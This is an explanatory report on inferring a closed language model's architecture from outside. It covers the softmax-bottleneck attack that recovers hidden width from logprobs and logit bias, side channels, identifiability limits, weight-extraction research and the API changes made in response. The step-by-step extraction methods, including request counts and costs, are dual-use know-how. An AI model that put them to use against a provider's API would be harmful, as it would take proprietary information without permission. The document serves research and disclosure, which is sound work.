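# Inferring a Model's Architecture from Outside, and What Published Documentation Adds

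## What a model's architecture is and what outsiders can see of it

A language model's architecture is the design of its network, meaning the kinds, number and width of its layers and how they connect. It does not include the model's weights, which are the billions of numerical values set during training. Two models with exactly the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

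Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its architecture from the files. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and the public can reach it only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers of the leading closed models mostly keep their designs secret, so researchers have developed ways to estimate them from outside, a practice called architecture inference. These methods all rely on some trace of the computation that turns a prompt into the next word.

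### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. One example is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model whose dimensions are listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Suppose a user sends it the words "The capital of France is".

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 entries. An embedding table holds a row of 2,880 values for every entry, and the network looks up the row for each token in the prompt. From then on, each token is a vector of that length. The length is the model's width, or hidden dimension, and papers usually write it as *d*.

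The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The number of layers, here 36, is the depth, *L*. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "is" comes to reflect "capital" and "France". A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector still has 2,880 values after the last layer.

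To get from there to a word, the network takes the last token's final vector, **h**, and multiplies it by an output matrix, **W**, which has one row for each vocabulary entry:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}$$

The result is a list of 201,088 raw scores, the logits. All of them are combinations of the same 2,880 numbers, a fact that the main attacks on width depend on. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

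$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here τ is the temperature; higher values flatten the distribution and lower values sharpen it. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (very probably "Paris"), appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next token.

APIs do not normally return logits, but some return logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 3, 1 and 0, then at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and their logprobs are −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The gaps between the logprobs match the gaps between the logits because each logprob is the token's logit minus the same constant, here 3.17. Some APIs also let the user set a logit bias, a number that the server adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. In this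 example, a bias of +2 on the middle token raises its logit from 1 to 3 and its probability from 0.11 to 0.49.

### Counting parameters

A model's parameter count is the number of values learned in training. A "dense" transformer uses nearly all of them to process each token. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each of its layers has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of the single larger one in a dense layer. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token. The four with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model therefore has both a total parameter count and an active count, which includes only the parameters used for a single token.

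The published dimensions are enough to rebuild both.

| Part of gpt-oss-120b | Calculation | Total | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 201,088 × 2,880 | 0.58B | not counted |
| Attention | 36 layers × 26.5M | 0.96B | 0.96B |
| Experts | 36 layers × 128 experts × 24.9M (4 experts when active) | 114.7B | 3.58B |
| Output matrix | 201,088 × 2,880 | 0.58B | 0.58B |
| Whole model, as OpenAI gives it | | 116.83B | 5.13B |

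Almost all of the model's parameters are in the experts, and the model uses about 4% of its parameters to process any one token. Dividing OpenAI's total for the feed-forward layers by the number of experts gives 24.9 million parameters per expert. This agrees with the size that *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) lists for an expert in the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

Even for an open-weight model, the parameter count varies slightly depending on who counts. OpenAI's count of active parameters includes the output matrix but not the embedding table. For gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI gives a total of 20.9 billion parameters, while *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* gives 20.3 billion. The difference is about the size of one vocabulary matrix, so the third digit of an outside estimate means little.

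The ratio between the two counts matters far more because it varies widely between models. Mixtral, an older MoE model, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them per token, or 28%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 61 layers, a width of 7,168, and 384 experts per layer. The router picks six of those experts for each token, and every token also uses one additional expert. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, or 3%. An outsider who knew only a model's exact active count could therefore still be wrong about its total by a factor of nine.

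Depth *L* and width *d* also describe less of newer designs than they do of a plain transformer, though they remain meaningful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four parallel vectors of 7,168 values between its layers. The network mixes them down to one vector at the entrance to each layer and spreads it out into four again at the exit. The model's width of 7,168 is therefore the width of each layer's input, and the stream between layers is four times wider. A later model from the same developer, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), divides its 40 layers into an encoder of 20 and a decoder of 20, so its depth is no longer the height of one uniform stack.

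### What an outsider can observe

How much anyone can work out about a model's architecture depends on what they can see. The levels of access below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

At the lowest level of access, the user sends a prompt and gets back only text, without probabilities. The user can still learn, for instance, which facts a model gets right and how often each answer recurs when they repeat a prompt. Many of the leading models now offer little more. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* labels the logprobs and logit bias settings "Ignored" for the interface through which its Claude models accept requests in OpenAI's format. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop the logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to turn reasoning off, so they never return logprobs.

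In July 2025, Google announced logprobs for its Gemini models as a way for developers to see why a model chose one word over another (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When a developer later asked on Google's forum why the feature had stopped working (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

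At the next level of access, the API returns one logprob per output token, for the token the server drew. If that token is "Paris", the user learns its probability but not that of "Lyon". Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that a modern API gives at least this much probabilistic information. The assumption fails for the models just described, which give none, but it still holds for others. For example, OpenAI's rule does not cover GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when a developer turns their reasoning off.

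Richer access combines top-*k* logprobs with a logit bias. Top-*k* means that the API lists the *k* most probable tokens at each position along with the one it drew. According to the reference page for OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, *k* can go up to 20 and the bias can range from −100 to 100, where the extremes effectively ban or force a token, although support varies by model. The two settings together reveal much more than either alone, because a user can bias an obscure token into the visible top 20, read its logprob, correct for the bias, and repeat this for other tokens until they have all 201,088 scores.

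Timing is the first example here of a side channel, a source of information other than the output the developer meant to provide. The usual measurement is the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. A deeper or wider model has more arithmetic to do in that interval, as does a model given a longer prompt. But the delay also depends on the internet connection, the queue at the server and the speed of the developer's chips. Timing doesn't fit neatly on a ladder of access levels, because anyone can measure it, including people who see only text. Researchers therefore choose whether to allow it. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, rule it out by assumption and use only the API's answers, while Ellis and colleagues use it, arguing that a provider cannot easily hide how long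 its servers take.

The last two levels require getting close to the hardware. An attacker may run a program on the machine that hosts the model, perhaps as another tenant of the same cloud server, and observe how the model's computation affects shared resources such as the processor's cache. An ordinary API customer has no obvious way to do this.

Someone with physical access can use a sensor instead of the program. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), researchers placed a cheap magnetic sensor near a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. The chip's magnetic field rises and falls with its workload and drops sharply when the chip pauses to synchronise between two steps of the computation. A recording of the field therefore shows where each step starts and ends, and the signal between pauses offers clues to the step's type and size.

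### Inference, extraction, distillation, theft and leaks

"Stealing" a model can mean several things, only some of which involve its architecture. Suppose OpenAI had kept gpt-oss-120b closed.

A researcher does architecture inference when they study a model's answers and conclude, for example, that its width is about 2,900 and its depth is between 30 and 40. These few numbers describe the model's design, but nobody could run a copy of the model from them.

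Model extraction aims to recover the weights themselves, such as the 579 million values in the output matrix, or to produce a working copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues tried to recover the output matrix from commercial models, and *Kraken* (2026) describes an attempt to read weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Extraction and inference overlap in the case of the output matrix, because it has *d* columns and recovering it also reveals the model's width. Carlini and colleagues also distinguish copies that only need to match the original's accuracy on some task from copies that need to give the same output as the original on every input, a goal they call fidelity.

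Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival could collect a few million of gpt-oss-120b's answers and train its own model on them. The student can have any architecture, and the rival may train it without learning any of the teacher's dimensions. Distillation is also a routine part of training. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to match them.

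In weight theft, an intruder breaks into the developer's systems and copies the file that holds the weights. For gpt-oss-120b, that file is 60.8 GiB and would fit on a memory stick. The thief then has the exact architecture too, rather than an estimate.

In a leak, someone with legitimate access passes information out. An employee might post a configuration file that lists 36 layers and a width of 2,880, without releasing any weights. Outsiders would then have precise figures but no guarantee that they were genuine. Architecture inference could help them check.

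### The documents

Developers also publish descriptions of their models, in documents whose names overlap. A technical report explains how the developer built and trained a model. It may give every dimension, as *DeepSeek-V4* does, or leave out the architecture. A system card accompanies a release and deals mostly with capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, and a model card is a shorter document of the same kind. OpenAI chose the name "model card" for gpt-oss because other people would build the model into their own systems, with safeguards OpenAI does not control. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, a template for the information that a developer owes to regulators and to the companies that build on its model.

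Anyone who wants to know how a closed model is built faces two questions. The first is how much of the architecture an outsider can infer at each level of access, and with what error. The second is how much a document adds to the best outside estimate, which can be measured as the uncertainty it removes. The answer to the second depends heavily on the first. For example, a reader who already knows the width to within a few percent gains little from a model card that gives it, but may learn a great deal from one line giving the number of experts.

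## What outputs can and cannot determine in principle

Suppose OpenAI added a 37th layer to gpt-oss-120b and set to zero the weights through which that layer's attention step and experts write their results. The new layer would add zero to the vector passing through it and leave it unchanged. The model would give exactly the same probabilities as before for every possible prompt. Yet it would have 37 layers instead of 36, and about 3.2 billion more parameters, most of which could take any value at all. With 100 such layers it would be 136 layers deep and have 438 billion parameters. Someone who saw only the outputs could never tell it from the original, however many prompts they tried. (They might notice that it was slow, but that is a different kind of evidence.)

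A property of a model is identifiable from outputs if no model with a different value of that property produces the same outputs. Whether that holds depends on which models are in the running. If 𝒞 is the class of models under consideration and *f*<sub>M</sub> is the function from prompts to probabilities that model M computes, then a property *a* is identifiable within 𝒞 when

$$f_M = f_{M'} \;\Rightarrow\; a(M) = a(M') \quad \text{for all } M, M' \in \mathcal{C}$$

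Outputs alone cannot determine a transformer's depth or parameter count, because adding a layer that passes its input through unchanged increases both without changing the outputs. Outputs might determine them within a narrower class of transformers that excludes such layers.

Outputs can still rule out designs that are too small. If a model's logits vary in 2,880 independent directions, no model of the usual design with a width of 2,000 could have produced them, because its logits would be combinations of only 2,000 numbers. A model wider than 2,880 could have produced them if it left some of its dimensions unused. So the outputs alone support only the claim that the width is at least 2,880. To conclude that it is exactly 2,880, an outsider has to assume that the developer didn't include unused dimensions, which is usually reasonable because they cost money to run.

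### Changes that leave the architecture alone

Many other changes to a network leave its outputs unchanged, but most of them alter only the weights. The simplest examples are in networks made of plain layers of neurons, where each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, then passes the sum through an activation function. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, only changes the order of the numbers in the file. If the activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, the weights and bias can also be rescaled without changing the outputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2*x* + 1) and has an outgoing weight of 3 has the same effect as one that computes ReLU(4*x* + 2) and has an outgoing weight of 1.5.

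Transformers have a symmetry of their own, which *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out for models that use RMSNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Take any rotation **Q** of the vectors that pass between layers. Multiply every matrix that writes to those vectors by **Q**, and every matrix **W** that reads from them by the reverse rotation, **Q**ᵀ. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before normalising gives the same result as rotating afterwards, and each reading matrix receives what it did before:

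$$(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}^\top)\,N(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}\,N(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{W}\,N(\mathbf{h})$$

Carlini and colleagues used this argument in 2024 to prove that an attacker can recover a transformer's output matrix only up to such a transformation.

These symmetries limit attempts to recover the exact weights. They matter much less for inferring the architecture, because a reordered, rescaled or rotated network has the same width, depth and parameter count as the original.

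Attention heads are harder to infer from outputs. An attention step usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own way of choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that different parameter settings for multi-head attention can compute exactly the same function. Outputs can't always determine the number of heads either, because two heads that always attend to the same tokens in the same proportions are equivalent to one head of twice the size.

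### How kinks expose the neurons of a ReLU network

Outputs can determine a network's architecture and weights if the class of networks is narrow enough. According to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025), Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that this is true of networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations, apart from trivial equivalences. The do-nothing layer is not a counterexample, because every layer of such a network applies the sigmoid, so none can pass its input along unchanged. But Fefferman's theorem assumes exact knowledge of the output for every possible input, which no finite number of queries can supply.

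*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gave a practical procedure for reconstructing a ReLU network from its outputs. Each neuron is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. The input space therefore divides into regions within which the network is linear. The output has a kink at the boundary between two regions, where some neuron switches.

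The shape of a neuron's boundary shows which layer the neuron is in. Suppose a network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two first-layer neurons, one that switches on when *x* rises above zero and one that does so for *y*. Their boundaries are straight lines, the two axes. Suppose a second-layer neuron switches on when 2·ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*y*) exceeds 1. Where *x* is negative, ReLU(*x*) is zero, so the boundary is the horizontal line *y* = 1. Where *x* is positive, the boundary slopes down at −2 until it meets the horizontal axis at *x* = 0.5, then runs straight down. It bends where it crosses the boundaries of the first-layer neurons, and the slope of −2 gives the ratio of the second-layer neuron's two weights.

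Rolnick and Körding proved that this holds generally. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, both neurons are in the same layer. The first layer has as many neurons as there are boundaries that never bend. Their algorithm queries the network along random lines to find kinks, uses nearby kinks to fit a flat surface through each one, and checks whether that surface continues far away without bending. It recovers both the architecture and the weights without prior knowledge of either.

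The proof assumes that every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, that the boundaries of connected neurons cross somewhere, and that neighbouring regions have different linear functions. It also excludes a set of networks that random weights would almost never produce. One example is a ReLU network with an added layer that only applies ReLU a second time, which changes nothing, so the added neurons create no kinks of their own. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The layers they were not varying had only 10 neurons each. They acknowledge that a developer could defeat the method by adding noise to the outputs.

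Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used the same kinks to get the weights far more precisely. They measured the output at a point and a small step to either side of it, and calculated

$$f(x+\delta) + f(x-\delta) - 2f(x)$$

The slope of the network's output changes only at a kink, and the size of the change in different directions reveals the weights of the neuron that switches there. Once the attacker has the first layer, they can peel it off and repeat the process on the next. The largest network the three researchers extracted had a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and 100,480 parameters. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. However, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture.

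Most later work makes the same assumption. Deeper networks proved much harder to extract. In 2024 a team led by Isaac Canales-Martínez reported extracting a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, but their experiments took the absolute values of the weights as given and recovered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found that complete attacks had in practice not got past about the third layer. They then extracted eight-layer networks completely, though with only eight neurons per layer.

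*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for convolutional networks, a common design for processing images in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image. The weights recovered from a kink are zero outside the patch, so they show its size, and the spacing between patches shows how far the network moves from one to the next. Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, but the deepest had three convolutional layers. They consider finding layer widths in fully connected networks a solved problem.

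### Why exact recovery stops short of production models

Nobody has come close to doing this to a commercial language model. Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons in 2024:

- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker can't move an input by a tiny amount to look for a kink.
- They use activation functions other than ReLU.
- They contain attention, normalisation and connections that skip past layers, which the attacks could not handle.
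- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network that anyone had extracted.
- Their APIs return outputs of limited precision.

Research in 2026 has weakened the second, third and fifth of these. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that an attacker who can feed any vectors to a single attention head can recover it with about *d*² queries, where *d* is the head's width. If the input is a single vector, all the attention goes to it, so the output reveals how the head transforms its input. With two vectors, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which the attacker can invert to get a linear equation in the attention weights.

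In December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) extracted a complete transformer layer, with eight attention heads, normalisation, skip connections and a modern feed-forward step, in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. The largest layer they extracted had a width of 256 and 1,049,088 parameters. Even when the target ran in BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant digits, the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's. Because the symmetries hide the individual weight matrices, the attack recovers combinations of the weights that determine the layer's behaviour.

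Large obstacles remain, though. Zheng and colleagues fed the layer vectors of their choice and saw its entire output vector. A customer of a commercial API can send only tokens, and sees at best some probabilities after all the layers have run. gpt-oss-120b also has about 110,000 times as many parameters as the layer they extracted. And their attacker already knew the layer's type, width, number of heads and feed-forward size, which are the unknowns in architecture inference.

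### Learning from models whose design is known

A different approach gives up on proof. Instead of asking which designs could have produced a set of answers, the outsider studies models whose architecture they know, learns what designs usually go with what behaviour, and applies the pattern to the unknown model. In the language of probability,

$$P(\text{design} \mid \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid \text{design}) \times P(\text{design})$$

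The 36-layer and 136-layer versions of gpt-oss-120b give the same answers, so the first factor on the right is the same for both. The second factor is lower for the 136-layer version, because developers hardly ever run models with 100 useless layers. This inference can therefore work where strict identifiability fails, but its reliability is limited by the collection of known models it draws on.

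*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a network's outputs can reveal its architecture, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained 10,000 of these with different combinations of settings, discarded the inaccurate ones, and combined some of the rest into ensembles, which left 11,282 models. They then showed 100 images to each of 5,000 models and trained another network, the metamodel, to predict 12 attributes of a model from its outputs. Most of the attributes concerned architecture, and the others described the training method and data. They tested the metamodel on 1,000 models that had not been used to train it.

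| Attribute (accuracy in %) | Guessing | Top answer only | Full probabilities | Specially designed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses max-pooling (a step that shrinks the image) | 50.0 | 58.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Number of convolutional layers (2, 3 or 4) | 33.3 | 38.9 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Number of fully connected layers (2, 3 or 4) | 33.3 | 33.7 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Parameter count (eight size classes) | 12.5 | 19.6 | 41.7 | 45.2 |
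| Average over all 12 attributes | 34.9 | 39.5 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

The metamodel was right about 73% of the time on average when given probabilities for all ten digits, but did little better than guessing when given only the top answer. Accurate models mostly agree on the top answer, so it reveals little about how they differ. For the last column, Oh and colleagues optimised the images to draw out the differences. Parameter count was still the hardest attribute in the table to predict exactly, although the metamodel's wrong predictions tended to be similar size classes.

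Using the metamodel means assuming that the unknown model comes from the same population as the known ones. To see what happens when it doesn't, Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on networks with two or three layers of each kind and tested it on networks with four of each. With the designed images, it kept 81% of its advantage over guessing on attributes other than the number of layers. It could not have predicted the number of layers correctly, because it can only output values from its training data, which did not include four.

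They also tested full-size image classifiers, using 19 public models from five design families. Each held-out model again belonged to one of the five families, and 100 queries were enough to identify which one 90% of the time, against 20% by chance.

This is a serious limitation for anyone studying a new closed language model, because its developer may have chosen a design that no public model uses. A predictor trained on ordinary transformers would still return a layer count for a model with a separate encoder and decoder, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the count would not show that the design was unfamiliar. We could not estimate the predictor's error on this model from its accuracy on familiar ones.

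### The two widths of GPT-2 Small

When Carlini and colleagues tested their width-finding attack on GPT-2 Small, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2019, they got 757. The published width is 768, which raises the question of what a correct answer would be. On five other open models, including the much larger LLaMA 65B, the attack was off by at most one.

They looked inside the model to find out why. They ran 10,000 queries, collected the final vector from each, and found that the vectors varied in only 757 independent directions. The other 11 seemed to be idle, much like the do-nothing layer. But when they repeated the calculation with more precise arithmetic, they found that all 768 directions were in use, though about a dozen carried a far weaker signal than the rest. In principle, then, sufficiently precise outputs could reveal the missing directions in GPT-2 Small, while no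 measurement of the outputs could reveal a true do-nothing layer.

If architecture means the design of the network as distinct from its weights, then GPT-2 Small's width is 768, and 757 is its effective width. The figure of 768 fixes the shapes of the matrices, and with them the parameter count, the memory the model needs and much of the computation needed to run it. The effective width depends on the trained weights and the precision of the arithmetic, so more training could change it without changing the design. There is still a case for calling 757 the real width, because it describes how the model behaves in normal use and is the width a user could hope to measure.

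The distinction matters when someone checks an outside estimate against a developer's document, because documents normally give the nominal width. The attack's estimate for GPT-2 Small is 1.4% below the nominal width, so a parameter count based on the square of that estimate would be about 3% too low.

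## Finding a model's width from its token probabilities

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues reported that they had measured the widths of five closed OpenAI models by applying linear algebra to the models' logits, and OpenAI confirmed that every figure was exactly right. Since then the leading developers have stopped providing most of the data the method needs. The best replacement is much less accurate and would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per model.

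### Why logits reveal the width

Take a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D. Its output matrix has one row for each token:

$$\mathbf{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose three prompts lead to the final vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 3). Multiplying each of them by **W** gives these logits:

| Prompt | Final vector | A | B | C | D |
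|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The third row of logits is twice the first plus three times the second. For token D, for example, 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1. This happens because the final vector (2, 3) is twice (1, 0) plus three times (0, 1), and multiplying by **W** preserves such combinations. Any fourth prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows. Someone who saw only the logits would find two independent rows however many prompts they tried, and could conclude that the model's width is 2.

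The same argument works at any size. Put the final vectors from *n* prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix **H**, which then has *d* rows. The matrix of all the logits is

$$\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{Z}) \le d$$

where the rank is the number of independent columns. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. It applies to any network that ends by multiplying a vector of *d* values by a matrix, whether or not the rest of the network is a transformer.

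The rank equals *d* if **W** and **H** both have rank *d*, so the outsider needs logits from at least *d* prompts, for at least *d* tokens. The model must also use all of its dimensions, which Carlini and colleagues consider very likely for large models. Their one exception was GPT-2 Small, with its dozen faint directions.

### Rounding, and the extra dimension in logprobs

Real logits have rounding errors. If the API returned 5.01 instead of 5 for token C in the third row, that row would no longer be an exact combination of the other two, and the matrix would strictly have rank 3.

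Singular value decomposition solves this problem. It splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. For the exact logits in the table, the singular values are 6.51, 2.37 and 0. With the rounding error, the last one becomes about 0.0016. The first value is about three times the second, but the second is about 1,500 times the third, so it is still clear that the model has two real dimensions. The attack's estimate is the position of the largest such ratio:

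$$\hat{d} = \arg\max_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_{i+1}}$$

where λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub> and so on are the singular values in descending order.

Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, every singular value was substantial, so no limit was visible. Prompts beyond 2,048 added only tiny singular values. The largest ratio between consecutive singular values came after the 2,047th, which gave an estimate one short of the true width. On LLaMA 65B, with a width of 8,192, the estimate was exact.

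APIs return logprobs instead of logits. Each logprob is a logit minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy model the constants are 2.63, 1.92 and 5.19, so the third row of logprobs is twice the first plus three times the second, plus 5.82 for every token. The toy model cannot raise all four logits by the same amount, because raising A and B by 1 each would raise C by 2. Subtracting the constants therefore adds a direction that the logits did not have, and logprobs can have rank *d* + 1.

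Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, removed the extra direction by centring the logprobs, which means subtracting the average for each prompt:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} y_j$$

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is the logprob of token *i* and *V* is the vocabulary size. The constant cancels. In the toy model, the third row becomes (−0.75, 0.25, 2.25, −1.75) whether one starts from its logits or its logprobs, and it is again twice the centred first row plus three times the second. Subtracting the logprob of one fixed token from all the others also works.

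### Rebuilding the full list of scores with logit bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API returned up to five logprobs per position, but it also accepted a logit bias on up to 300 tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the values for the rest of the vocabulary.

Suppose *R* is the most probable token after some prompt, and the outsider wants the logit of an obscure token *i*. They add a large bias *B* to token *i*, which moves it into the visible top five alongside *R*. The bias also changes the constant that the softmax subtracts, but it changes it equally for both tokens, so the difference between their logprobs is unaffected by the constant:

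$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The three-token vocabulary from earlier has logits of 3, 1 and 0. If we add a bias of 10 to the last token, the API returns log probabilities of about −0.001 for that token and −7.001 for the first. The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias leaves −3, the true gap between their logits.

With five visible logprobs, one request can compare four tokens with the reference token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the width takes far fewer, because logits for slightly more than *d* tokens are enough. For a width of 4,096, that is about 1,050 requests per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests further by biasing the model to repeat a chosen token many times, so that each request revealed logits at many positions.

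Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same request. They suspected that copies of the model on different hardware were giving slightly different results. To tell the versions apart, they left two tokens unbiased in every request and used the gap between those tokens' logprobs to identify which version had answered. They estimated that with four versions in use, this raised the number of requests per prompt from 25,000 to 133,000.

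The attack can also work without logprobs. John Morris and colleagues had shown in 2023 that an outsider can raise the bias on a token until it becomes the model's most likely token. The bias at which this happens gives the token's logit relative to that of the previous most likely token. The best version that Carlini and colleagues tested needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with a quarter of a request when the API returned five logprobs.

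### Five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission in advance to attack five of the models it was selling on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width found | Requests (upper limit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | $800 |

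This evidence is unusually good because the attack was tested on closed models behind a commercial API, and the developer checked the answers. Most tests of architecture inference use open-weight models, on the assumption that closed ones behave similarly. However, the three models with published widths were already small and old at the time, and Carlini and colleagues did not have permission to try the attack on GPT-4.

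The researchers published the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 partly because OpenAI had deprecated those models, so disclosure could do no harm. They withheld the gpt-3.5-turbo widths at OpenAI's request. OpenAI has since deprecated gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and announced that it will shut the model down on 28 September 2026, so the same reasoning would now favour publishing at least that model's width.

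### The estimate of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California discovered the same attack independently and did publish their estimate of the width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a slightly later version. On small Pythia models, the singular values dropped at exactly the true width. On gpt-3.5-turbo, they dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650.

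The published estimate is nevertheless 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that developers traditionally choose powers of two, and that faulty outputs could only make the width look larger. If 504 of their outputs had been corrupted, for example, a width of 4,096 would have looked like 4,600.

This guess may be right, but the argument from powers of two is weak, because some OpenAI models have widths that aren't powers of two, such as babbage-002 (1,536) and gpt-oss-120b (2,880). A width of 4,608 (36 × 128) would fit the measurement without any corrupted outputs. The data support a width of at most about 4,650 much better than they support 4,096 in particular. Even the withheld figures might not establish this model's width, because they belong to other versions of the model.

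Finlayson and colleagues then suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, since that was typical of known transformers with a width of 4,096. They warned that the total could be much higher if the model used a mixture of experts. Width alone is a poor guide to size. Ellis and colleagues list 14 open models with a width of 2,048 and total parameter counts from 1.2 billion to 30.5 billion.

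### What the recovered matrix contains

Singular value decomposition of the same logits also recovers the output matrix **W**, but only as the product **WG**, where **G** is an unknown invertible *d* × *d* matrix. No amount of output data can remove **G** entirely, because a different output matrix would give the same logits if the final vectors changed to compensate, as with the rotations described earlier. In the toy model, doubling the first column of **W** and halving the first value of every final vector leaves all the logits unchanged.

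Carlini and colleagues spent $4 to recover this disguised matrix for ada and $12 for babbage. To check each result, they found the **G** that best aligned it with the true weights. The remaining error was typically 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models. They did not extract the matrices of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

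The matrix reveals little else about the architecture, but it identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that a model's space of possible outputs works as a signature. An output from one saved version of a Pythia model fitted only that version's space, and not even the spaces of the versions saved just before and after it. An outsider could use this to detect that a developer had replaced a model without announcing it, and to tell whether the width had changed. If the outputs changed but the space did not, the developer might only have edited a hidden prompt.

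### API changes and defences

Both teams' methods depended on logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini's paper also describes developers' options.

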